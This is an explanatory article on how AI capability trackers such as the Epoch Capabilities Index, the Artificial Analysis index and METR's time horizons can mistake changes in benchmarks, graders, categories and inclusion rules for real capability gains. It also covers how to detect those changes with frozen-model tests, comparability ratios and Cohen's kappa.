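# How AI progress trackers mistake measurement changes for capability gains, and how to detect it

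## How a model's score reaches a progress tracker

An AI progress tracker is a published index, leaderboard or trend line that follows how capable AI models are over time. Nearly all trackers rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. When a tracker's line goes up, readers usually conclude that models have improved, and they are usually right. But the score also depends on how people choose the tasks, write the software that runs them, grade the answers and compute the final number, and they revise all of this as models improve. A revision can change a model's score when the model itself hasn't changed, and a score change of this kind is called a measurement artefact.

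### Four trackers

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a composite index, which combines results from several benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the results themselves, so readers can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the November 2026 record at 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers use the index to judge the pace of progress, and gamblers use it to settle bets. The rules of the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* cover the possibility that Epoch revises its method before the year ends.

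The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, produced by a company that tests language models, is also a composite index, but it is a plain weighted average. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General. The index summarises performance on mostly text-based tasks in English. Artificial Analysis offers it to people comparing models, and also reports the cost of running the suite on each model.

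METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals are first timed on most of the tasks. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

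METR's chart has spread well beyond specialists. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it, and that the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

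ARC Prize's ARC-AGI leaderboard covers three generations of puzzles that test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, puts the system in interactive environments it has not seen before. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against cost per task, because ARC Prize counts efficiency as part of intelligence. The charts show general-purpose models beside programs that contestants built for ARC Prize's competitions.

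### From task to published number

Producing and publishing a model's score involves nine choices: category, benchmark, benchmark version, scaffold, sampling settings, access to the model, grader, aggregation and publication. Terminal-Bench, which gives models tasks to carry out by typing commands in a computer's terminal, is a convenient example of how a score reaches the Artificial Analysis index.

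The publisher first decides which ability each benchmark represents. Artificial Analysis, for example, puts Terminal-Bench under Coding. In October 2026, the company renamed its Agents category Knowledge Work and moved GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, into it from General. That move could change a model's scores in both categories even if all its answers stayed the same.

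The publisher chooses the benchmarks in each category. Replacing an easy benchmark with a hard one lowers every model's average at once. The publisher changes the list often, dropping GPQA Diamond from the index in September 2026 and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, in October.

A benchmark can also change while its name stays nearly the same. Artificial Analysis first used 44 tasks from Terminal-Bench's "hard" subset, then the 89 tasks in version 2.1, and now uses the 66 in version 4.0. Version 2.1 included fixes to instructions and the computing environment. If faulty instructions made a task impossible, fixing them makes it solvable for old and new models alike.

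A language model by itself only produces text. To work at a terminal, it needs a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and memory that turn its text into actions. The scaffold is part of the harness, the software that runs the whole test, from giving the model its task to recording the score. (ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis both use "harness" to mean the scaffold alone.) When Artificial Analysis moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, it also replaced the Terminus 2 scaffold with mini-swe-agent. Because the benchmark and the scaffold changed at once, readers cannot tell from the index alone which change moved a score. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

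The sampling settings come next. Temperature controls how random the model's word choice is, and reasoning effort controls how much reasoning it does before answering. Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. It runs each Terminal-Bench task three times and reports pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Changing the reasoning effort alone can change a score. ARC Prize's charts can show one model as several connected points, one for each level of effort.

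Evaluators often reach a model through an API, a connection to a company that hosts it. An open model may have a dozen hosts, and its score varies between them because some return errors or cut answers short. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) to take GPQA Diamond properly, and that several hosts allow fewer.

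The grader is the program, answer key or judging model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Terminal-Bench uses a suite of automatic tests, and the model must pass all of them. Open-ended answers need a judging model. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the judges of three benchmarks with a single newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. If a new judge is more lenient than the old one, scores rise even when the tested models have not improved.

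Aggregation turns the graded answers into one figure. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, so a ten-point gain on it adds one point to the index. Statistical aggregation is harder to follow by hand. In early 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that restrains the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Epoch fits the ECI to all its data jointly, so a model's value can shift a little when results for other models arrive. The formula can also change. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's switch to a new statistical model.

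Last, the publisher decides what to show. ARC Prize leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, so raising that limit could produce a new record from an old system. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs four or more normalized benchmark scores in the range from 0.1 to 0.9 to get an ECI value, so a model with three such scores is missing from the chart until somebody adds a fourth.

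Published figures also become outdated when a tracker revises them, and readers can easily mix figures from different vintages. A vintage is the complete set of a tracker's figures as published on a given date. In September 2026, METR's explanatory page still used a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 as an illustration, although METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had re-estimated it in January at 214 minutes (3 hours 34 minutes). A reader who compared the older figure for GPT-5 with a current one for its successor would overstate the progress between them.

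### The frozen-model test

Evaluators can detect the effect of a measurement change with a frozen-model test, in which they re-run an old, unchanged model under the new measurement. Any change in its score beyond noise is an artefact of the measurement, because the model is the same.

Take an invented case. An old model scored 60 on version 1 of a benchmark. A new model scores 72 on version 2, and the tracker's line climbs by 12 points. Evaluators then run the old model on version 2, where it gets 69. The climb splits in two:

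72 − 60 = (69 − 60) + (72 − 69) = 9 + 3

Nine of the 12 points come from the test and three from the model. Without the re-run, a reader would credit the new model with four times its actual lead.

This split measures the new version's effect on the old model, and the effect on the new model may differ. Suppose evaluators also run the new model on version 1 and it scores 66. The test then accounts for 72 − 66 = 6 points and the model for 66 − 60 = 6. Both splits are correct. They differ because the two versions separate the models by different amounts, perhaps because version 2 has more tasks that both can do. A tracker should print all four scores when they are available, but often the old version or the old model no longer exists to be run.

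In its January revision, for example, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, moved to different evaluation software, and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Anyone who had re-run only one of these models would have been wrong about even the direction of the other's change, so a frozen-model test needs several models, spread from weak to strong. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models also make the trend line steeper, although no model has changed.

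METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It could rule out the software as the main cause because it had also run five models on the old tasks under both systems, so only the software changed. This is the cleanest form of the test, but METR couldn't run it for every model because some of the 33 it had estimated under the old method were no longer publicly available.

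### Hidden ability, noise and small gains

Measurement artefacts can lower scores as well as raise them. A fault in the harness or grader can hide a capability the model already had, and fixing the fault then looks like a sudden advance. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave SciCode programs 60 seconds to run during grading and counted slow but correct code as failed. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. If it had applied the new limit only to new models, the extra time would have raised their scores relative to those of older models.

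A score below the guessing rate can show that a test understates a model's ability. GPQA Diamond offers four choices, so blind guessing earns about 25%. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat over 16 runs, because the model often failed to put its answer in the required format and got no credit. Grading software that accepted more formats would raise the score even if the model knew no more science. A harder test can also hide a real gain. Suppose an old model scored 60 on the original test but scores 50 on a harder version, where its successor scores 60. A tracker that compares the two 60s shows no progress, although the successor is ten points better on the same test.

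Random noise differs from an artefact, though the two look alike on a chart. Epoch AI ran one gpt-oss model on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%. Six points on 198 questions is about 12 questions, and Epoch saw variation of that size even when it repeated a single setup, so the settings may not have caused the spread. In the invented case above, a three-point lead on a benchmark of this length would be about six questions, too few to show from single runs that the new model is better.

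Repeating an evaluation distinguishes noise from artefacts, because only noise averages out over many runs. Epoch AI measured the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, give or take 3 points, compared with a reported score of 65%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Epoch attributes it to differences in settings, but could not identify which ones.

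Noise carries through to composite indices. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3, an earlier model, was more than three points wide (145.3 to 148.5), so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

Some gains are neither artefacts nor noise but still matter little in practice. A frozen-model test won't catch them, because the old model's score does not change. For example, the size of a gain can be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30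 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The tasks can also differ too much from the work people care about. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real labour, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. It found that models do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR tried messier work in its November 2026 update by having models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

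## When the categories change: taxonomy drift

Trackers sort tasks into categories such as science or coding. Taxonomy drift is a change in what a category includes while its name stays the same, or nearly the same. This happens often, but readers follow each category over time as if its contents were fixed.

Taxonomy drift takes four forms. A publisher can add easier, harder or different items to a category, as METR did when it enlarged its task suite. It can move an item from one category to another. It can change the rule that decides whether an item counts at all. Or it can widen a label's definition without renaming it. One revision often combines several of these changes, which makes their effects hard to separate.

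Drift often takes less work to detect than other artefacts, because evaluators may not need to rerun any models. If only the sorting rules have changed, they can sort the same scores or records under both the old and new rules.

### A test that moved out of science

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In September 2026, it made up half the weight of the Scientific Reasoning category in version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. CritPt, a test of physics reasoning, made up the other half. In October, for version 5.0, Artificial Analysis replaced the full exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of its questions, and put it under General. It also renamed Scientific Reasoning to Science, raised the category's weight in the index from 20% to 25%, and gave most of that weight to a new test.

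The category had already changed once that year under its old name. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPQA Diamond a quarter of the category's weight in version 4.1, and the September revisions removed the benchmark.

| Index version | Name of the category | Tests, with their share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (June 2026) | Scientific Reasoning | HLE 50%, GPQA Diamond 25%, CritPt 25% |
| 4.3 (September 2026) | Scientific Reasoning | HLE 50%, CritPt 50% |
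| 5.0.1 (November 2026) | Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 60%, CritPt v2 hard subset 40% |

If a reader draws a "science" line from version 4.3 to version 5.0.1, its two ends have no test in common. In version 4.3, the score measures how well a model answers exam questions and solves physics problems. In version 5.0.1, most of the score comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, in which a model works through 70 research tasks at a computer terminal, taking up to 1,000 steps on each. A model could score higher on Science by getting better at operating a terminal, without learning any new science.

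Even the physics test is different, so this part of the line can fall while models improve. Artificial Analysis built the hard subset by removing the 30 of CritPt v2's 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the remaining 40 scores 71% on the full set (50 of 70) but 50% on the hard subset (20 of 40).

The General category changed too. In version 4.3, AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, made up half its weight, and two tests of work with long texts made up the other half. Both long-text tests have left the category, and HLE-Diamond now makes up 40% of it. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing HLE-Diamond scores directly with the old HLE scores, because its HLE evaluation uses 2,158 text-only questions while HLE-Diamond includes 272 with images.

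Either category is reasonable for the exam, because it tests both knowledge and reasoning. Other trackers have always classified it differently. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists both HLE and GPQA under "General Reasoning". The mistake is to treat the old and new categories as one series after a publisher moves a test between them.

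Moving a test from one category to another can even raise the average of both. For example, a model might score 60 and 40 on two science tests and 20 and 30 on two general ones, for averages of 50 and 25. If the test with the score of 40 moves to the general category, the science average rises to 60 because it loses its lower score, and the general average rises to 30 because it gains a score above its previous average. If the two categories have equal weight, the overall score rises from 37.5 to 45, even though the model's score on each test is the same.

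If the publisher lists the score on every test, a reader can easily undo this kind of artefact by moving the test back to its old category and recalculating both averages. This wouldn't be enough to connect version 4.3 to version 5.0.1, since Artificial Analysis replaced the tests as well as recategorising them.

### Rules about what counts

Some trackers count things instead of averaging scores, and their totals depend on an inclusion rule. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the documentation for its database of AI models grew in July 2025 from covering only "notable" models to covering every machine learning model that Epoch had recorded. A later version of the documentation listed 3,731 models, of which 1,128 met at least one criterion for notability. By those figures, someone who counted notable models before the change and all documented models after it would find 3.3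 times as many, although Epoch had only described more of its records.

The rule for notability has also changed. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* counted a model as highly cited if its paper had more than 1,000 citations. By June 2026, Epoch AI's *Inclusion* had raised the threshold to 5,000 and added a criterion for expensive training. The higher citation threshold excludes some models, while the cost criterion lets others in. The changelog did not include the new threshold as of May 2026, and Epoch AI's main database page still listed the old one in July, so a researcher who relied on either could easily miss the change.

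A rule can also become stricter while its wording stays the same. To qualify on cost, a model must have cost at least $1 million to train, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If the record rises from $100 million to $500 million, the minimum rises from $1 million to $5 million. Recent models are also less likely to qualify on citations, because a paper needs years to collect the required 5,000. Counts for the latest years are therefore too low at first and rise later.

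The AI Index takes its yearly counts of notable models from Epoch's database, and comparing the headline counts across editions can mislead. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) reported 40 notable models from the United States and 15 from China for 2024. *Research and Development* (2026) reported 50 and 30 for 2025. These figures suggest that American output grew by a quarter and Chinese output doubled, yet the 2026 edition also reports that releases fell in all major regions. If both the 2025 counts and the reported decline are correct, the current count for 2024 must be at least 51 for the United States and at least 31 for China, which is more than twice the 15 originally reported for China.

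According to a footnote in the 2026 edition, Epoch keeps adding new and historic models, so counts for past years can differ between editions. The totals alone don't show how much of the revision came from late additions and how much from changed criteria. A trend is more reliable when every year's count comes from the same edition, though the newest year will still look low because some of its models haven't been added yet.

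Capability indices have inclusion rules too. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the ECI leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings, which rank models by pairwise contests, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis uses a fixed formula to convert one such rating to that range before adding it to its own index. If Epoch did the same, benchmarks it now excludes could enter the ECI and change models' values.

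### Wider definitions and the comparability ratio

The standard measure of how far a new rule moves a count is the comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = count under the new rules ÷ count under the old rules, on identical records

When the international classification of causes of death changes, health statisticians code the same death certificates under both editions. Because the deaths are the same, any difference in the counts comes from the classification. If the ratio of the new count to the old count for a cause is 1.3, the new edition assigns it 30% more deaths. The same method works for AI incidents, models or occupations.

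A well-documented AI example involves business adoption rather than model capability. Since 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until October 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". In November the Bureau replaced that phrase with "any of its business functions", which added uses such as marketing, administration and finance. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17% as soon as the question changed.

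Dividing 17 by 10 gives a ratio of about 1.7. This is an approximation, because the Bureau did not put both questions to the same firms at the same time, so some real growth could be mixed in. But real growth can't account for much of the seven-point jump. Under the old question, the share took most of 2025 to rise from 7% to 10%, a pace that would add well under one point in a month.

Readers can divide later figures by this ratio to compare them with those from the old question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Dividing the top of that range by 1.7 gives about 12%, a rise of roughly two-thirds from the 7% of early 2025, whereas the unadjusted figure suggests a near tripling. This method assumes that the ratio has stayed constant. That assumption becomes less safe over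 time, because the gap between the two questions will widen if AI spreads faster in marketing than in production.

Borrowing a ratio from another dataset is riskier still. In European surveys, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Before turning to the new American figures, the St. Louis Fed applied the European relationship to the early-2025 figure and got an estimate of 34%. The same relationship applied to October's 10% gives about 45%, but responses to the new question put the share at 17%. The St. Louis Fed suggests that wording explains part of the remaining gap, since the European survey covers eight specific technologies and the American one uses a single general question. The borrowed ratio would have overstated the effect of the new definition several times over.

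Counts of the tasks or occupations that AI can handle are prone to the same error. A tracker might count an occupation once AI can do half of its tasks unaided. If the publisher starts accepting tasks that AI can do with a person checking the result, the total rises on the day of the change. Splitting one occupation into three can also raise the total. A comparability ratio would reveal either effect if someone applied both sets of rules to the same list of jobs and test results.

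### Incidents, and agreement between classifiers

Incident trackers are harder to check, because a person or a program has to judge every report. The OECD runs a monitor that searches the world's news for cases in which AI caused harm (incidents) or could plausibly have done so (hazards). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor used traditional machine learning to sort the news until November 2024, and now uses language models. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest. The models then label each article separately, and these labels can override the event's first label.

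*Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024) reported that the old system had found 12,883 incidents and hazards by the end of August 2024. Some were doubtful. A search for Slovenia returned two incidents, one of which was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions. It was linked to Slovenia by an article that compared the company's electricity use with the country's. A stricter classifier would drop such cases and lower the count, even if AI were causing as much harm as before.

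The OECD has been relabelling its older records with the new method, which is the right remedy. Until that is complete, a chart that spans November 2024 combines results from two different classifiers. The OECD's methodology page doesn't give the number of incidents for the same period under both systems, so nobody can calculate a comparability ratio from it. The page also gives two figures for the monitor's daily output of incidents and hazards, about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor has added "Hazards" to its name, but this did not widen the count, because the total from August 2024 already included them.

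A comparability ratio has a blind spot: it shows only the net change. If a new classifier drops 100 incidents and adds 100 others, the ratio is exactly 1. Evaluators therefore also need to know how often the two classifiers agree on individual cases, and the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two classifiers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. In an invented example, evaluators sort the same 1,000 news reports twice.

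| | Incident under the new rules | Not an incident under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Incident under the old rules | 180 | 20 |
| Not an incident under the old rules | 80 | 720 |

If the old rules find 200 incidents and the new rules find 260 in the same data, the comparability ratio is 1.3. A tracker that published 200 incidents last year under the old rules and 286 this year under the new ones would show an apparent rise of 43%. Dividing 286 by 1.3 gives an estimated 220 incidents under the old rules, a rise of 10%.

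The two sets of rules agree on 900 of the 1,000 reports, a proportion of 0.90. By chance, both would classify a report as an incident in 0.20 × 0.26 of cases and as not an incident in 0.80 × 0.74, for an expected agreement of 0.644. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.644) ÷ (1 − 0.644), or about 0.72. Suppose the four cells held 100, 100, 100 and 700 reports. Each set of rules would produce a count of 200 incidents and the ratio would be 1.0, but kappa would fall to about 0.38, because half the incidents in the old count would have been replaced by others.

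The correction for chance matters most when incidents are rare. The OECD monitor examines about 1,000 events a day and keeps very few. Two classifiers that each flagged 1% of events at random would agree 98% of the time and still have a kappa of about zero. Kappa also depends on how common incidents are in the sample, so evaluators should publish the whole table, not just kappa.

They also need a baseline, because two people who apply the same rules will disagree on some reports. If their kappa is 0.72 as well, the disagreement between old and new rules is no greater than ordinary inconsistency. Such inconsistency appears in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which used a language model to reclassify the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, under newer taxonomies. In spot checks, the model's rating of harm severity differed from a human's by one or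 two points for roughly 20% of incidents. If the model tends to give higher ratings, errors of that size could produce an apparent rise in severe incidents.

Mylius also says the tool calls the latest version of Claude Sonnet. This keeps the classifier up to date, but the classifier can then change whenever Anthropic releases a new version, even if nobody edits the taxonomy. A tracker that relies on such a tool should use a fixed version. When it upgrades, it can reclassify the whole archive with the new version.

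### Separating score change from mix change

For trackers that average scores, a short calculation shows how much of a category's rise comes from its changing contents. Let *w* be the weight of each test within the category and *s* a model's score on it, with 0 marking the old period and 1 the new one. The sign Σ means that the terms for all the tests are added up. The category average goes from Σw₀s₀ to Σw₁s₁. Adding and subtracting Σw₁s₀ splits the difference into two parts:

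Σw₁s₁ − Σw₀s₀ = Σw₁(s₁ − s₀) + Σ(w₁ − w₀)s₀

The first part on the right is the score change, which is zero if no test score changed. The second is the mix change, which is zero if no weight changed. Demographers use the same kind of split to compare the death rates of a young population and an old one.

Suppose a category has two tests, and the best scores on them stay at 40 and 60 while the publisher changes the tests' weights from 50/50 to 20/80. The category average rises from 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 to 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56. The score change is zero, and the mix change is (0.2 − 0.5) × 40 + (0.8 − 0.5) × 60 = −12 + 18 = 6, so the entire six-point rise comes from the new weights.

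When scores and weights both change, the split between them depends on which weights are used to measure the score change. Suppose a new model scores 45 and 62 on the same two tests, which brings the average to 58.6. With the new weights, 2.6 points of the rise come from scores and 6 from the mix. With the old weights, the figures are 3.5 and 5.1. Both splits add up to the full 8.6 points, and a tracker can avoid favouring either by publishing the midpoint, about 3 points from scores and 5.6 from the mix.

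Mix change can also be negative. When Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from Scientific Reasoning, it gave that benchmark's quarter of the category's weight to CritPt. A hypothetical model scoring 90 on GPQA Diamond and 30 on CritPt would have lost 15 points in the category from that switch alone.

The formula requires someone to run an older model on any test that enters a category, because the mix change includes that test's old score even though its old weight is zero. To continue the old Scientific Reasoning line into Science, evaluators would need several models that each have scores on HLE, the original CritPt, Terminal-Bench-Science and the hard subset of CritPt v2. For each of those models, the difference between its two category averages comes entirely from the mix change.

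## When a benchmark's tasks are corrected, added or replaced

A benchmark can keep its name and category while its tasks change. Publishers correct faulty tasks, add harder ones when models can do most of the existing set, and sometimes abandon a benchmark for a new one. In the first half of 2026, METR enlarged the task suite behind its time horizons, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

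### FrontierMath's answer key

FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Tiers 1–3 cover undergraduate to advanced graduate mathematics, and Tier 4 is research-level. A model submits its answer as a short program, and the grader checks whether the program's output matches the answer key. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. However, a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the key is wrong.

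The true error rate in FrontierMath was far higher than the estimate published at its launch. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people were checking the flags. Version 2 came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

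The ceiling that such errors create is simple to calculate. Suppose a share *e* of the problems have a wrong key, and a model truly solves a share *p* of all problems. If the errors are spread evenly, then

score = p × (1 − e)

Even a perfect model scores only 1 − e, or 58% when e is 0.42. A model that solves a share p of the problems loses p × e, so stronger models lose more. With the same e, a model that solves 10% of the problems loses about 4 percentage points, and one that solves 90% loses about 38.

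Epoch AI had found a similar limit before it knew about the errors. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it counted every problem that any model had solved on any run and got 57%. It guessed that the total would stay below 70% even with further runs of the same models. Wrong answer keys probably explain part of that limit, but the close match between 57% and 58% may be a coincidence, because some sound problems were surely still too hard for the models and some faulty ones may have been solvable.

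Models scored higher on the same problems after the answer key was corrected. The table shows three models with Tier 4 scores on both versions, excluding the two problems that Epoch has made public.

| Model | Tier 4, v1 (48 problems) | Tier 4, v2 (41 problems) | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 12.5% | 19.5% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 35.4% | 72.5% | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 78.0% | 38.4 |

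The scores for GPT-5 Pro come from Epoch's own runs, reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The scores for GPT-5.5 come from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), whose v2 figures for both GPT-5.5 models come from a secondary leaderboard. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5 a slightly higher v2 score, about 75%.

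Bogaart and colleagues describe the rankings on v2 as similar to the old ones, with higher scores for all models. Digital Applied concludes that a benchmark full of errors can still rank models, provided that the errors affect all of them proportionally. These three models did keep their order, but the gaps between them changed. GPT-5.5 Pro led GPT-5 Pro by 27 points on v1 and by 58.5 on v2. The faulty key had hidden more than half of the difference between the two models, so v1 understated progress.

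A reader who joins the two versions makes the opposite mistake. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6%. Two months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on v2. The difference splits as in the frozen-model test:

87.8 − 39.6 = (78.0 − 39.6) + (87.8 − 78.0) = 38.4 + 9.8

About four-fifths of the apparent gain comes from the change in measurement. The remaining 9.8 points are four problems out of 41, which could partly be luck.

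The corrections can't explain all of the 38.4 points. GPT-5.5 Pro had solved 19 problems on v1, and Epoch corrected 12 in Tier 4. Even if the model had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, it would have reached only 31, but it solved 32. At least one extra success must have another cause, and probably several do, since a model that fails nine problems out of 41 is unlikely to get every corrected one right. Random variation or a difference in setup could explain them. The 39.6% on v1 came from OpenAI's announcement of the model, and Epoch has warned that OpenAI's own runs may use a stronger scaffold or more computing power.

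Scores from the old and new versions of a benchmark stay mixed long after a correction. Epoch initially re-ran only a selection of notable models on v2, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. In October 2026, LLM Reference still listed GPT-5.5 Pro's old Tier 4 score of 39.6% alongside v2 scores, ranking it eleventh when its v2 score would have tied for seventh.

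### METR's longer tasks

METR enlarged its suite because the strongest models could do nearly everything in it. Its January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite are unchanged. It removed or revised tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty, or models could get credit without doing the work.

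Of the 53 revised tasks, 26 got new estimates of how long they take people. A new estimate can change a model's time horizon even if its answers stay the same. For example, if a model passes a task that METR re-rates from two hours to four, its estimated horizon goes up. The risk is greatest for the long tasks, because METR has timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate under the old suite and 2.3 times under the new one. But the estimates also shifted, and the rise for GPT-5 and the fall for GPT-4 were part of a pattern. Estimates for the four other 2025 models in METR's comparison rose by between 7% and 29%, and the estimate for a second version of GPT-4 fell by 35%. Most of the new values lie inside the old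 confidence intervals, so any single shift could be noise, but together the shifts make the trend steeper.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (partly old estimates) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow about 4.6-fold in a year at a doubling time of 165 days, and about 6.9-fold at 131 days. METR describes the change as 20% faster progress, which is roughly how much the doubling time shrank, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%. Some of the change may come from the choice of models, since METR estimated horizons for fewer models on the new suite and the two sets only partly overlap.

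The figure since 2019 stayed the same because METR could not re-estimate every model on the new suite. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and combined them with new estimates for later models. The three unchanged estimates strongly affect the slope of the trend line because they are far from the rest in time. METR found that a straight line fit the combined estimates slightly less well than the old ones.

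So the unchanged doubling time of 196 days is weak evidence that the choice of tasks doesn't affect the long-run trend. At that rate, the roughly 2,500 days from early 2019 to late 2025 contain about 12.8 doublings. If the earliest models would also have lost half their horizon on the new suite, as one version of GPT-4 roughly did, the same period would contain one more doubling, and the average doubling time would fall to about 181 days.

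METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. This could produce the observed tilt if, for example, the added short tasks were harder for AI than expected from the time humans take, and the added long ones easier. METR considers the new suite better and accepts that it now measures a slightly different quantity. It also points out that the new doubling time since 2023 is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But the new figure is at the very edge of that interval, which allows for a completely new set of tasks. That is a large shift given that 155 tasks appear in both suites, some of them in revised form.

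### The change of software

In the same revision, METR replaced Vivaria, software it had built itself, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, METR ran three models in all four combinations of old and new software and tasks. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
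|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

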